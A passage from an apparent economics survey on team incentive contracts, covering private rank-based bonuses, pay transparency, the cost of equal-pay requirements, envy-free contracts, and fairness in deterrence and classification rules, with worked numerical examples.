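The firm can't achieve this by promising everyone 3.43, because all three might then shirk. A lone worker would gain only 3.43/8 = 0.43 from an effort that costs 1. To prevent this, the scheme must include the possibility of a worker who is certain to work, even if such a worker almost never appears. The 2020 version of *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* describes a random draw that does this. For two workers, the firm picks a random starting number and secretly makes one worker the leader and the other the follower. The follower's number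 is one higher than the leader's, and neither worker knows which role they have.

With three workers, the firm can pick a whole number from 0 to 99 and put the workers in a random order. It adds 1 to the number for the first worker, 2 for the second and 3 for the third, then tells each worker only their own result. Each worker's bonus depends on what they can infer about their rank from that result.

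| Worker's number | Possible ranks, all equally likely | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 8 |
| 2 | First or second | 5.33 |
| 3 to 100 | First, second or third | 3.43 |
| 101 | Second or third | 2.67 |
| 102 | Third | 2 |

A worker with number 1 works whatever the others do. A worker with number 2 knows that either a colleague has number 1 and is certain to work, or both colleagues have higher numbers. That makes a bonus of 5.33 enough to work for. A worker with number 3 knows that anyone with number 1 or 2 will work, so none, one or two colleagues are sure to work, with equal probability, and a bonus of 3.43 is enough. The same argument applies to number 4, and so on up to 102.

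On average, 98 percent of workers get 3.43, and the total is 10.34. The firm can bring the total as close to 72/7 (about 10.29) as it likes by drawing from a wider range, but can't reach it exactly.

The guarantee depends on workers knowing their numbers. If workers with a bonus of 3.43 knew only the bonus, they could all shirk together, because nearly all their colleagues would have the same bonus. Someone with number 57 has to know that people with lower numbers will work.

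### Why equal pay becomes the cheapest option

Each rank must go to one of the three workers, so their expected contributions always add up to 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 7/8, however the firm arranges the ranks. Each bonus is 1 divided by the worker's expected contribution, so pessimistic workers are disproportionately expensive. Two workers who expect to contribute 1/8 and 1/4 need bonuses of 8 and 4, or 12 together. If both expect to contribute 3/16, they need 5.33 each, or 10.67 together. The firm can keep saving money by evening out beliefs until all three workers expect to contribute 7/24.

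More elaborate private schemes can't do better. In any scheme that guarantees work, some offers must make work worthwhile whatever colleagues do. Others must make it worthwhile once workers with those first offers are sure to work, and so on. If this process stopped before it reached every offer, everyone with a remaining offer could shirk in equilibrium. Every such scheme therefore ranks its offers, and Halac and colleagues prove that a scheme built directly on a ranking costs no more. As a scheme's cost approaches the minimum, the bonuses of identical workers must approach the same amount.

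Private offers also remove the jumps in pay between nearly identical workers. The next table applies the two theories to workers with moderately different effort costs.

| Cost of effort | Published bonus | Private bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 8.00 | 3.77 |
| 1.21 | 4.84 | 4.15 |
| 1.44 | 2.88 | 4.53 |
| Total | 15.72 | 12.45 |

The published scheme pays the least to the worker with the highest effort cost, while private bonuses rise with effort cost. They rise less than proportionally because the firm arranges the draw so that workers with higher costs are more likely to come later in the order, where they can count on more colleagues to work. With this technology, some secrecy about rank is useful unless each worker's effort cost is at least four times the next lower one.

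The gap between the schemes widens quickly as the team grows. The table shows total bonuses when each worker's effort costs 1 and each shirker halves the chance of success.

| Workers | Enough if everyone expects the others to work | Private, equal | Published, unequal | Published, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.3 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 25.8 | 62 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | 100.1 | 2,046 | 10,240 |

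In a team of ten, someone who expects all nine colleagues to shirk would add only 1/1,024 to the chance of success by working. A published scheme has to pay at least one person enough to work despite that belief. A private scheme has to pay that much only for a few unlikely numbers.

### A public rule with a private draw

The scheme hides only colleagues' offers from each worker. Workers know the range of the draw, how the firm shuffles them and which bonus goes with each number. Before choosing their effort, they also learn exactly how much they will be paid for a success. The scheme doesn't require workers to be naive, because their beliefs about the draw are correct. The ride-hailing drivers in Haupt and Hitzig's model, by contrast, don't know their own rate.

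Those beliefs are correct only if the firm follows the draw. A dishonest firm could give all three workers the number 102 and a bonus of 2. Each would assume that the other two had lower numbers and would work, so the firm would pay 6 instead of about 10.3. No worker could detect this from their own contract. Halac and colleagues assume that the firm can commit to its scheme. A real firm would have to make the draw trustworthy, perhaps by letting an outside auditor check it. The auditor would need to see all three contracts together.

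Even an honest draw reduces the workers' combined rent, from 11 under the published hierarchy to about 7.3. The worker who would have received 8 loses the most, while the one who would have received 2 gains 1.4. But private bonuses are worth paying if a success is worth more than about 11.8 to the firm, while published bonuses are worth paying only if it is worth more than 16. Between those values, workers earn a rent only under the private scheme.

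Halac and colleagues suggest that private offers could make risk-averse workers better off overall by spreading money more evenly, but this doesn't happen in the standard formulation, where a worker's utility is the utility of pay minus a fixed cost of effort. To guarantee work, the published bonuses must be worth 8, 4 and 2 units of utility, and the private ones 3.43 each, whatever the workers' attitude to risk. Private offers therefore distribute utility more equally but lower the total.

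### When workers can compare contracts

The scheme can fail if workers can prove to each other what they have been offered. Suppose three workers hold the numbers 41, 42 and 43 and show each other their contracts. They now know that all three bonuses are 3.43 and that nobody is certain to work, so it is again an equilibrium for everyone to shirk.

A worker might try to prevent this by keeping their contract private, but Halac and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which every worker discloses theirs. If one refused, the others would assume that worker had the contract that would most discourage them from working. Because every worker discloses, the firm cannot guarantee work for less than it would pay with published bonuses.

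This gives firms a reason to ban conversations about pay, as many private employers in the United States do. It also complicates the case for pay-transparency laws, which aim to reduce discrimination. In this model, a firm that cares only about profit pays identical workers equally when contracts are secret and unequally when they are public. Halac and colleagues conclude that either transparency may be counterproductive or firms discriminate for other reasons. Transparency may still help if the other reason is a manager's prejudice, which the model does not include.

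The disclosure argument also assumes that workers who compare contracts will settle on the worst equilibrium. With three bonuses of 3.43, each worker gets 2.43 if everyone works and 0.43 if everyone shirks. Colleagues who trust each other enough to show their contracts could probably agree to work. The threat to the firm is greatest when workers can exchange proof of their pay but can't coordinate their effort.

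### Does the firm need a guarantee?

Winter shows that if workers can coordinate, the firm can pay everyone the lowest bonus. With a bonus of 2 each, a worker gets 1 if everyone works and 0.25 if everyone shirks, so the whole team is better off agreeing to work. Once they all expect each other to work, nobody gains by breaking the agreement. A short meeting could therefore cut the firm's cost from 14 to 6, without unequal or secret bonuses.

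The firm pays even less if workers act one after another and each sees what the earlier ones did. If the first worker shirks, the others will too, so shirking cuts the chance of success from 1 to 1/8, and a bonus of 8/7 is enough to prevent it. The second worker needs 4/3 and the third needs 2, for a total of about 4.5. Pay is again unequal, but now the last worker gets the most, because no one comes afterward to respond to shirking. In this team, the firm saves money by making effort visible but loses money by publishing bonuses. Many jobs don't allow workers to see earlier effort, however, because people have to work in parallel or can't observe each other.

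A person who can do all three tasks at a cost of 1 each doesn't have to predict what colleagues will do. That person compares working on all three tasks with working on none, and needs a total bonus of only 24/7. The firm needs a team only if the project is too large or too varied for one person.

A firm willing to hide workers' own bonuses from them could get its guarantee for little more than 6. In one scheme from Halac and colleagues, each worker has a small independent chance, say 1 percent, of being offered 8. A worker who doesn't get this offer receives 20,000 if the project succeeds and the other two workers both got it, and nothing otherwise. The 20,000 is therefore at stake only when the other two are certain to work, which is when the worker's own effort contributes most. The firm pays 6.18 in total on average. But it would have to pay the 20,000 in about 3 projects out of 10,000,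 and workers would have to be risk-neutral and believe that it would pay. Halac and colleagues call this kind of secrecy possibly unrealistic.

Bad equilibria are a smaller problem when efforts are substitutes. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) proves that a principal can then convert a contract with a good equilibrium into one where every equilibrium is as good, up to a constant factor. This holds even if agents coordinate through shared random signals.

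### An experiment on unequal rewards

Whether people get stuck in the bad equilibrium is an empirical question. *Treating Equals Unequally* (Goerg, Kube and Zultan, 2009) tested Winter's theory with 105 participants at the University of Bonn, in groups of three. Each participant chose whether to work at a cost of 90 Taler (an experimental currency worth 1.25 euro cents each). If none, one, two or three people worked, the group produced 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when efforts were complements, and 20, 55, 80 or 100 when they were substitutes.

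In some groups, each member received a reward of 4 Taler per unit. In others, the experimenters randomly assigned the members rewards of 3, 4 and 5 Taler. The rewards therefore totaled 12 Taler per unit in every group. Members knew each other's rewards. The table shows what a participant would gain by working, before subtracting the cost of 90.

| Efforts | Reward per unit | No colleague works | One colleague works | Both colleagues work |
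|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 3 | 60 | 75 | 105 |
| Complements | 4 | 80 | 100 | 140 |
| Complements | 5 | 100 | 125 | 175 |
| Substitutes | 3 | 105 | 75 | 60 |
| Substitutes | 4 | 140 | 100 | 80 |
| Substitutes | 5 | 175 | 125 | 100 |

When efforts are complements and all three rewards are 4, everyone working and everyone shirking are both equilibria. With rewards of 5, 4 and 3, the person offered 5 always gains by working, which makes work worthwhile for the person offered 4 and then for the person offered 3. When efforts are substitutes, these unequal rewards should lead the people offered 5 and 4 to work and the person offered 3 to shirk.

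The experimenters tested unequal rewards with both complements and substitutes, but equal rewards only with complements. Participants made one decision without knowing that more would follow, and then played five more rounds in the same group. With complements, groups with unequal rewards achieved almost the maximum output, while groups with equal rewards did significantly worse. Unequal rewards also did significantly worse with substitutes than with complements, as the theory predicts. People with the lowest reward regularly worked when efforts were complements, so resentment did not cancel the benefit of inequality.

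The failure of equal rewards is surprising because participants didn't need much optimism for work to be worthwhile. A participant with a reward of 4 should have worked if they thought each colleague was at least 22 percent likely to work. But the stakes were small. A participant lost 10 Taler, about 12 cents, by working alone and gained the same amount by working with one colleague.

Goerg and colleagues also found that effort depended strongly on a participant's own reward and very little on the rewards of the other two. This is further evidence against resentment, but it doesn't fit well with Winter's explanation, in which the person with 3 works because the colleagues' larger rewards make their effort predictable. The experiment supports the prediction about output more clearly than the reasoning behind it. The experiment also didn't test private pay, since every participant knew the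 whole group's rewards.

### Redesigning the work

A firm can guarantee effort under equal pay without keeping pay secret. In Hatakeyama (2025), *Incentives and discrimination*, the firm chooses both pay and how the work fits together. In one example, two consultants, Alice and Bob, have to produce an analysis and a report. The project's chance of success equals the completed share of whichever part is less complete.

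If Alice does the whole analysis and Bob the whole report, one person's effort achieves nothing without the other's. Neither would work for any bonus if they expected the other to shirk, so the firm can't guarantee that either works. If each does half of both parts, each consultant's effort raises the project's chance of success by 50 percentage points whether or not the other works. The firm can then guarantee that both work by publishing a bonus for each of twice the cost of effort.

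Hatakeyama proves that if the firm can choose freely among technologies that succeed for certain when everyone works, the cheapest one raises the chance of success by the same amount for each additional person who works. With three workers, the chance rises from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each worker then adds 1/3 whatever the others do, so a published bonus of 3 each guarantees that everyone works, at a total cost of 9.

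Redesigning the work makes each contribution equal to the average, much as the private draw makes each worker expect the average contribution. If the firm couldn't reduce the 1/8 chance of success when nobody works, the best it could do would be three equal steps of 7/24. The published bonus would then be 24/7, the limit that the private draw approaches. The firm would need neither secrecy, which workers could undo, nor a draw, which it could fake.

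The weak point of Hatakeyama's result is the free choice of technology. If Alice is a much better analyst than Bob, splitting both tasks between them would waste her skill. Hatakeyama rules out this loss by assuming that every available technology is certain to succeed when everyone works. His result is most useful where people can share tasks without doing them worse.

### Other people who might see the contract

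In Halac and colleagues' model, private pay makes bonuses more equal because coworkers can't see each other's contracts. Gan and Li (2025), in *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns*, find the opposite effect when outside employers can't see workers' contracts.

Suppose half of all workers are able, though nobody knows which, and effort costs 1. Without effort, every worker succeeds 20 percent of the time. With effort, able workers succeed 80 percent of the time and weak ones 40 percent. Effort therefore adds 0.4 to the average worker's chance of success, so it is worthwhile only if a success brings the worker at least 2.5 in bonus and future pay combined.

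How much a success raises a worker's future pay depends on what outside employers believe. If they expect effort, they think a worker who succeeded is able with probability 2/3, compared with 1/4 for one who failed. If future pay is 3 times that probability, success raises future pay by 1.25 relative to failure, and the firm needs a bonus of only 1.25. But if outside employers expect shirking, success reveals nothing about ability and the bonus has to be 2.5.

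A firm that wants to guarantee effort with a single bonus must pay 2.5. It can lower the average bonus to about 1.87 by announcing a range from 1.25 to 2.5 and privately assigning each worker a bonus within it. Workers at the top of the range are certain to work. Outside employers know this, so they give some credit for success, which lets the firm pay the next workers slightly less, and so on down the range. If outside employers could see each worker's contract, the firm would have to pay everyone 2.5. Gan and Li note that privacy can increase pay differences among workers who look identical.

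Published pay can also be equal if workers are uncertain about something other than each other's contracts. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, studies a planner who publicly offers subsidies for joining a project before anyone knows exactly how attractive it will be. Suppose joining costs each of two people 3, and each gains 4 if both join. If everyone knows these figures, the planner has to cover one person's full cost, and the other then joins without a subsidy.

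In Heijmans's model, each person instead sees a slightly inaccurate signal of how attractive the project is compared with staying out. Someone whose signal is on the borderline thinks the other person is equally likely to join or stay out. A subsidy of 1 is then enough, since half of 4, plus the subsidy, covers the cost of 3. The planner pays both people 1, and the total falls from 3 to 2. As in the private draw, nobody is sure that others will stay out, so nobody needs a bonus large enough to make joining alone worthwhile. But Heijmans's result requires everyone to know both subsidies, whereas the private draw works only if nobody knows the others' bonuses.

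## How much can an equal-pay requirement cost the principal?

Winter's firm paid identical workers unequally because it wanted a guarantee that everyone would work. A more ordinary reason for unequal pay is that some workers need a larger reward because they find the job harder or contribute less to the result. If pay must be equal, the principal has to overpay the workers who need less or leave out those who need more.

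### A team the principal can choose

Ding and colleagues study a project that is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds. When the workers in a set S make an effort, it succeeds with probability f(S). The principal promises each worker a share of the project's value, payable on success. As in Winter's team, the smallest share that makes worker i work alongside the rest of S is the cost of effort, cᵢ, divided by the worker's marginal contribution:

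αᵢ = cᵢ / [f(S) − f(S without i)].

The principal chooses S, pays nothing to anyone outside it, and keeps (1 − the sum of the shares) × f(S).

This requires only that everyone in S working is an equilibrium, whereas Winter's firm needed it to be the only equilibrium. The difference matters little here because Ding and colleagues assume that efforts are substitutes, a term they use to include contributions that simply add up.

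Suppose worker A adds 0.5 to the chance of success and needs a share of 0.30, while worker B adds 0.4 and needs only 0.05. Neither contribution depends on what the other worker does.

| Whom the principal motivates | A's share | B's share | Chance of success | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, unrestricted pay | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.585 |
| Both, equal pay | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.360 |
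| A alone | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.350 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.380 |

When the principal must offer equal pay to everyone it wants to work, it motivates only B. With unrestricted pay, A earns a rent of 0.12 and B a rent of 0.025, but under the requirement neither earns any rent. The principal loses 0.205, and the workers lose 0.145 between them.

The price of non-discrimination is the largest ratio, over all possible projects and workers, of the principal's best unrestricted payoff to its best payoff under equal pay. In the example the ratio is 0.585/0.38, or 1.54. Ding and colleagues prove that with two workers it never exceeds 1 + 1/√2, about 1.71, so the principal keeps at least about 59 percent of its unrestricted payoff.

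Their worst case is close to the example. A adds 0.5 and needs a share of 0.293, while B adds 0.354 and needs almost nothing. The principal gets 0.604 with unrestricted pay, but only 0.354 from motivating A alone, B alone or both at equal pay. If one of these three options yielded more, the principal would choose it and lose less.

### Groups that double in size

For larger teams, Ding and colleagues find a limit on the principal's loss by showing that some part of the original team is always worth keeping at equal pay. They rank the workers in the best unrestricted contract from the largest share to the smallest, then divide them in that order into groups of one, two, four, eight and so on.

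Suppose the principal motivates only the group of four and pays each of them the largest share that any of them had. The three workers ahead of this group in the line each had at least that share in the original contract. Equal pay for the four therefore costs no more than those three and the first member of the group would have received in total under that contract. The four will still work, because their contributions don't shrink when the others leave.

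The same argument applies to every group, so the principal keeps at least as large a fraction of each success as before, whichever group it picks. Because efforts are substitutes, the groups' separate chances of success add up to at least the whole team's chance. With m groups, the principal therefore earns at least 1/m of the original payoff by picking the best one.

Three workers make two groups, a thousand make ten and a million make twenty. The ratio therefore grows at most in proportion to log n, where n is the number of workers. (Ding and colleagues give the number of groups as log₂ n rounded up, which is one too few when n is a power of 2, but this doesn't affect the rate of growth.)

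In one constructed example, the loss grows with the size of the team. A version with ten groups has 1,023 workers, with 1 in the first group, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on up to 512. Each group adds 0.1 to the chance of success. To motivate a group, the principal must pay it 2.5 percent of the project's value, split equally among its members. If pay can differ between workers, the principal can motivate everyone with 25 percent of the value and keep 75 percent.

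Under equal pay, each further group adds 0.1 to the chance of success but roughly doubles the wage bill. Four consecutive groups cost 37.5 percent of the value and leave the principal with a payoff of 0.25. A fifth raises the bill to 77.5 percent and cuts the payoff to 0.11. The principal does best with three groups and part of a fourth, which gives a payoff of 0.254, about a third of the original.

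With m groups of this kind, the principal can afford only about log m of them, so the ratio grows like m/log m. Since m is itself about log n, the ratio grows like log n/log log n, slightly slower than the upper limit. Both rates grow very slowly. With twenty groups and about a million workers, the ratio is only 4.6.

### Allowing some inequality

Some organisations limit pay differences without abolishing them. Ding and colleagues mention Mondragon, a Spanish federation of co-operatives, where the ratio of the highest pay to the lowest ranges from 3 to 9 depending on the co-operative. If β is the largest ratio allowed, the worst case for two workers is exactly

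1 + 1/√(β + 1).

The next table shows the percentage of its unrestricted payoff that the principal keeps in the worst case with two workers and in the example with 1,023 workers.

| Largest pay ratio allowed | Two workers, worst case | The team of 1,023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 34% |
| 2 | 63% | 43% |
| 4 | 69% | 52% |
| 8 | 75% | 60% |

In the example of A and B, allowing a small pay difference leads the principal to motivate both agents instead of only B. If A may earn 1.1 times as much as B, motivating both yields 0.385, slightly more than motivating B alone.

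The permitted ratio has to grow with the team to keep the loss in large teams below a fixed limit. Ding and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough, a ratio of √n guarantees the principal at least a third of its unrestricted payoff and a ratio of n guarantees half. They again split the team into groups, this time grouping workers whose shares already lie within the permitted ratio, so hardly anyone's pay has to rise. But in a team of 10,000, √n is 100, far more than a co-operative committed to equality would accept.

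### Closing the gap

Ding and colleagues conjectured that their bad example shows the true rate of growth and that the doubling argument overstates it. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026), in *Equal-Pay Contracts*, independently prove an upper bound that grows like log n/log log n. Their "price of equality" is the same ratio that Ding and colleagues study, and both groups judge a contract by its best equilibrium. The bound covers every case in the conjecture, so it settles the question.

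It also covers cases where workers choose among several kinds of effort and where f belongs to a wider class of functions called XOS. An XOS function can describe a project with several possible plans, where contributions add up within each plan and the team uses the plan with the highest total.

The new proof also divides the line of workers into groups, but each group grows until equal pay for its members would take half of the project's value. If this gives h groups, an average group originally cost at most 1/h, because the original shares sum to at most 1. Equal pay raises that to about a half, which is possible only if shares fall by a factor of about h/2 from the start of one group to the start of the next. Over h groups, they fall by a factor of about (h/2)ʰ.

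Workers with shares below 1/(2n) can all go into one extra group, because even n of them would cost less than half the value. The proof treats a worker with a share above 1/2 separately, so the remaining shares range from 1/2 down to 1/(2n), a factor of n. So (h/2)ʰ cannot be much larger than n, which limits h to the order of log n/log log n.

The result gives the right rate of growth but a very weak guarantee for any actual team. The constants in the proof guarantee a principal with 1,000 workers only about 1/7,000 of its unrestricted payoff, while the cruder doubling argument guarantees a tenth.

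### When a complete team is worth more

The loss can grow much faster if f is only subadditive, meaning that two teams together never achieve more than the sum of what each would achieve alone. Subadditivity still allows a worker's contribution to jump when the team is complete. Feldman and colleagues give an example in which the ratio grows at least in proportion to √n.

In a version with 100 workers, a team of k workers produces an expected value of 10 + k if k is below 100, and the full team produces 119. Each member of the full team therefore adds 10, but a member of most smaller teams adds only 1. Effort costs one worker, a specialist, 2.5 and each of the other 99 workers 0.05. To get all 100 to work, the principal must give the specialist 25 percent of the value and each ordinary worker 0.5 percent. The principal keeps the remaining 25.5 percent of 119, or 30.3.

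The principal can't pay 25 percent each to 100 people. Without the specialist, each ordinary worker adds 1 and needs 5 percent, so the principal does best by motivating five of them and keeping 11.25. The ratio is 2.7, and about 23 in the corresponding example with 10,000 workers.

Here it does matter that the model requires only that there be an equilibrium in which everyone works. An ordinary worker with a 0.5 percent share works only because everyone else does, and if one colleague shirks, that share is worth a tenth of the cost of effort. A principal that wanted to guarantee that everyone works, as Winter's firm did, couldn't count on the 30.3 in the first place.

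In another model, each worker has a separate project with its own visible result. The ratio can then be as large as the number of workers, according to Feldman and colleagues' account of work by Feng, Ma and Xiao.

### Finding the best contract

These ratios compare the best contracts of each kind, but a principal may be unable to find either. When contributions add up, the best equal-pay contract is easy to compute. The principal can go through the possible pay levels, list who would work at each, and add people in order of their contribution. With unrestricted pay, each worker's pay is set separately, and finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. But fast methods can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

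In most other cases, equal pay doesn't make the search much easier. When efforts are substitutes, Feldman and colleagues' fast method finds an equal-pay contract worth at least a fixed fraction of the best one, but no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best unless P = NP. For XOS projects where workers choose among several kinds of effort, no method limited to a manageable number of queries about the project can guarantee any fixed fraction, with or without equal pay.

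### Why the worst case is a poor forecast

A worst-case ratio describes the most unfavourable project possible. In the team of 1,023, the top worker contributes as much as 512 of the lowest-paid workers combined and needs 512 times the share of any one of them. Few employers would put such different workers under the same pay rule.

The principal loses much less with a less contrived team. Suppose ten workers each add 0.1 to the chance of success and need shares evenly spaced from 0.02 to 0.06. With unrestricted pay, the principal keeps 0.6. Under equal pay, the principal motivates the eight cheapest workers and keeps 0.473, which is 79 percent of the unrestricted payoff, although the doubling argument guarantees only a quarter. If the ten workers were identical, equal pay would cost the principal nothing.

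The comparison also favors unrestricted pay because it assumes that the principal knows every worker's cost and contribution exactly, and that workers don't mind earning less than a colleague. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) cites Akerlof and Yellen's argument that people work less hard when their wage is below what they consider fair. If they do, the principal earns less from unrestricted pay than the model predicts, and requiring equal pay costs less than the model predicts. The Bonn experiment found little sign of such resentment, but it tested only small stakes.

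### Is equal pay the right test of fairness?

Chen and colleagues propose a different test. A contract is fair if neither of two team members would gain by swapping shares, given that everyone then reconsiders whether to work. Equal pay always passes because swapping equal shares changes nothing, but some unequal contracts also pass.

The unrestricted contract for A and B fails the swap test. A's share is 0.30 and B's is 0.05, which is worth 0.045 to B when both work. If they swapped shares, A would stop working and the chance of success would drop to 0.4, but B's expected pay would still rise to 0.12. To remove B's envy, the principal has to raise B's share to 0.133, which is also worth 0.12 when both work. The principal then keeps 0.51, and A stays in the team. Passing the swap test costs the principal 0.075, compared with 0.205 for equal pay.

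When efforts are substitutes, the cheapest fair contract for a given team always has this form. Everyone gets the share they need or a common minimum, whichever is larger. The minimum is the largest value, over all workers i in the team, of

(share i needs) × f(S without i)/f(S).

In effect, it is a minimum wage that depends on the team. The rule can still produce results that many people would call unfair. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, two workers have the same cost of effort, but one contributes twice as much. The more productive worker is easier to motivate and so gets a share of 0.133, while the other gets 0.2. Neither envies the other, because if they swapped shares, the less productive worker would stop working and the more productive one would gain nothing.

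The principal can still lose more than half of the unrestricted payoff when this test replaces equal pay. Chen and colleagues prove that the best fair contract earns at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract. In the team of 1,023, it therefore earns no more than 0.37, compared with 0.75 for the best unrestricted contract. The test allows little inequality, since no two members' shares in a fair contract can differ by more than a factor of 2, with at most one member excepted.

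Equal pay can itself cause envy when people do different jobs. *Algorithmic Fair Contracts* (Castiglioni, Chen and Li, 2025) describes two equally able workers and two tasks that always succeed when a worker makes the effort. The effort cost is 1/4 for one task and 1/2 for the other. Equal pay has to be at least 1/2 per task, so the worker with the easy task earns a rent at least 1/4 higher than the other's. Giving both tasks to one worker leaves the other with nothing and just as envious. Paying 1/4 for the easy task and 1/2 for the hard one removes the envy and costs the principal less.

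Their test also counts the envy of people who get no task, which can make the requirement extremely expensive for the principal. Suppose there is a single task worth 1. A skilled worker succeeds half the time at a cost of 1/4 and needs a share of 1/2, which leaves the principal with 0.25. An unskilled worker succeeds 1 percent of the time at a cost of 0.001. The unskilled worker would expect a profit of 0.004 if offered the skilled worker's share, and so envies the skilled worker. The only envy-free solution is to give the task to the unskilled worker, which earns the principal 0.009. Making the unskilled worker even less capable can make the ratio between the principal's two payoffs arbitrarily large.

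Tolerating envy of 0.004 would restore the whole 0.25 in this example. That seems a sensible concession, and Castiglioni and colleagues show that permitting a fixed amount of envy limits the loss. The equal-pay requirement and the swap test instead avoid the problem by ignoring anyone the principal leaves out, which may not benefit Worker A.

### One formula for two workers

A principal can also treat people alike by giving them the same pay formula, even if it makes one person's pay depend on another's results. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, studies a manager who has two identical workers with separate tasks but doesn't know everything they could do. The manager judges a contract by the lowest payoff it could bring across all the hidden options the workers might share.

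In the main example, a success is worth 1, and the known way of working costs 1/4 and always succeeds. The best individual bonus is 1/2. In the worst case, the workers also know a costless shortcut that succeeds just over half the time. They take it, and the manager keeps about 0.25 per worker.

The manager does better to pay each worker 2/3 if both succeed and nothing otherwise. The worst case is now a series of shortcuts, each a little easier and less reliable than the last. When one worker takes a shortcut, the other has less reason to work and takes an easier one, but each worker's chance of success never falls below a half. Because the manager pays only when both succeed, pay falls if the workers do worse than the manager had hoped. When each worker's chance is a half, both succeed only a quarter of the time, so average pay per worker is 1/6 and the manager keeps 1/3.

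Kambhampati also considers discriminatory contracts, which reward each worker only for their own result but at different rates. In his numerical analysis of this example, he finds none that beats the shared formula. Different rates do help the manager in another example, where the workers have the same hidden options, because a shortcut that tempts one worker limits how badly the other can perform. That advantage disappears if the workers' options can differ.

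## Does one rule for everyone give every group the same reason to make an effort?

Equal treatment can also mean giving everyone the same test and the same reward for passing, which may leave one group with much less reason to make an effort than another.

If passing is worth r to an agent, the basic model's condition for working becomes

c ≤ r(p₁ − p₀),

where c is the cost of effort, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of passing with and without it. The right-hand side is the incentive the rule gives. It can differ between groups, because a test may detect effort better in one group than in another.

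Suppose everyone takes the same test, and passing earns a reward of 10. Effort raises the pass rate from 0.3 to 0.9 in group A and from 0.4 to 0.7 in group B, so it is worth making at a cost of up to 6 in group A but only 3 in group B. Someone whose effort costs 4 would therefore make it only if they were in group A. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups, 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B make the effort.

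Without a better test for group B, the principal can equalise incentives only by making something else unequal.

| What the principal does | Incentive in A | Incentive in B | What differs between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, same reward | 6 | 3 | The incentive |
| Randomises A's results | 3 | 3 | The decision rule |
| Doubles B's reward | 6 | 6 | The reward |

In the second row, the principal accepts three quarters of the members of A who pass and one quarter of those who fail. Members of A then have the same chances of acceptance as members of B, but half of those in A who used to work no longer do.

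### Deterrence and prediction

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) shows why a principal that wants to deter people should not use group membership when a test works equally well for both groups, even if this would improve its predictions. In the paper's model, an adjudicator sees each person's group and a noisy signal of whether that person committed a crime. People know what they would gain or lose by committing a crime. The adjudicator commits to a rule in advance and wants as little crime as possible.

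For example, suppose a tax authority fines evaders 10. In both groups, its evidence against an honest taxpayer is weak with probability 0.6, mixed with probability 0.2 and strong with probability 0.2. For an evader, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The gain from evasion is spread evenly between 0 and 6 in group X and between 0 and 10 in group Y.

An authority that cares about accuracy fines people who are more likely than not to have evaded, given the evidence and their group's evasion rate. In group Y, where half the members evade, mixed evidence is enough for a fine. In group X, the authority ends up requiring strong evidence. The table compares this approach with the rule that deters evasion best.

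| | X, accurate rule | X, deterrent rule | Y, both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed for a fine | Strong | Mixed or strong | Mixed or strong |
| Incentive to be honest | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Members who evade | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Honest people fined | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Evaders who escape | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of fined people who evaded | 60% | 31% | 69% |

A fine for a kind of evidence deters evasion if evaders are more likely than honest people to produce that evidence. Mixed evidence meets this condition whatever the group's evasion rate, because evaders produce it with probability 0.3 and honest people with probability 0.2. People can't change their group by behaving better, so a rule that uses group membership only distorts their incentives. In the example, ignoring group membership halves evasion in group X.

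The deterrent rule produces equal error rates, since honest people in both groups face the same risk of a fine and evaders in both have the same chance of escaping one. But a fine is much stronger evidence of guilt in Y than in X. A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica objected that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Researchers then proved that, except in special cases, a rule cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' underlying rates differ.

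Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, point out that if error rates and stakes are the same across groups, a person's incentives don't depend on their group. Jung and colleagues' result therefore gives a principal interested in deterrence a reason to prefer equal error rates. This argument applies only to behaviour that people can still change when they learn the rule.

The authority must commit to its rule, as it must with spot checks. Once group X has responded to the deterrent rule, only 37.5 percent of its members with strong evidence against them are guilty. If the authority reconsidered each case, it would let them all off, and evasion would rise again.

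The result also assumes that the authority cares only about reducing crime. The deterrent rule fines 40 percent of honest people, and an authority that cared about wrongful fines might accept more evasion to reduce them. For the result to hold, the evidence must also be equally informative about both groups. If it isn't, as with groups A and B, the best deterrent rule makes each group's incentive as large as possible. Jung and colleagues suggest treating unequal error rates as a sign that something may be wrong earlier in the process, such as in how officials collect the evidence.

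They also consider police who choose which group to search and want as many successful searches as possible. The police shift their searches towards the group with more crime until both groups have the same crime rate. The best rule for judging the people they search still has equal error rates, but in some cases this division of searches produces more crime than any other.

### When accuracy discourages compliance

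Commitment can do harm if the principal has a different aim. In Penn and Patty's *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), the designer announces a rule first and may care only about classifying people correctly. People privately know how hard it is for them to comply with a requirement, and the designer sees only a noisy score.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, acceptance is worth 4. The cost of compliance follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 16 percent would comply without any incentive. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1 for people who comply and 0 for those who don't. The table adds two simple rules to the two they compare.

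| Whom the designer accepts | People who comply | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.5 | 98% | 69% |
| Scores above −0.26 | 91% | 85% |
| Nobody | 16% | 84% |
| Scores below −1.55 | 7% | 87% |

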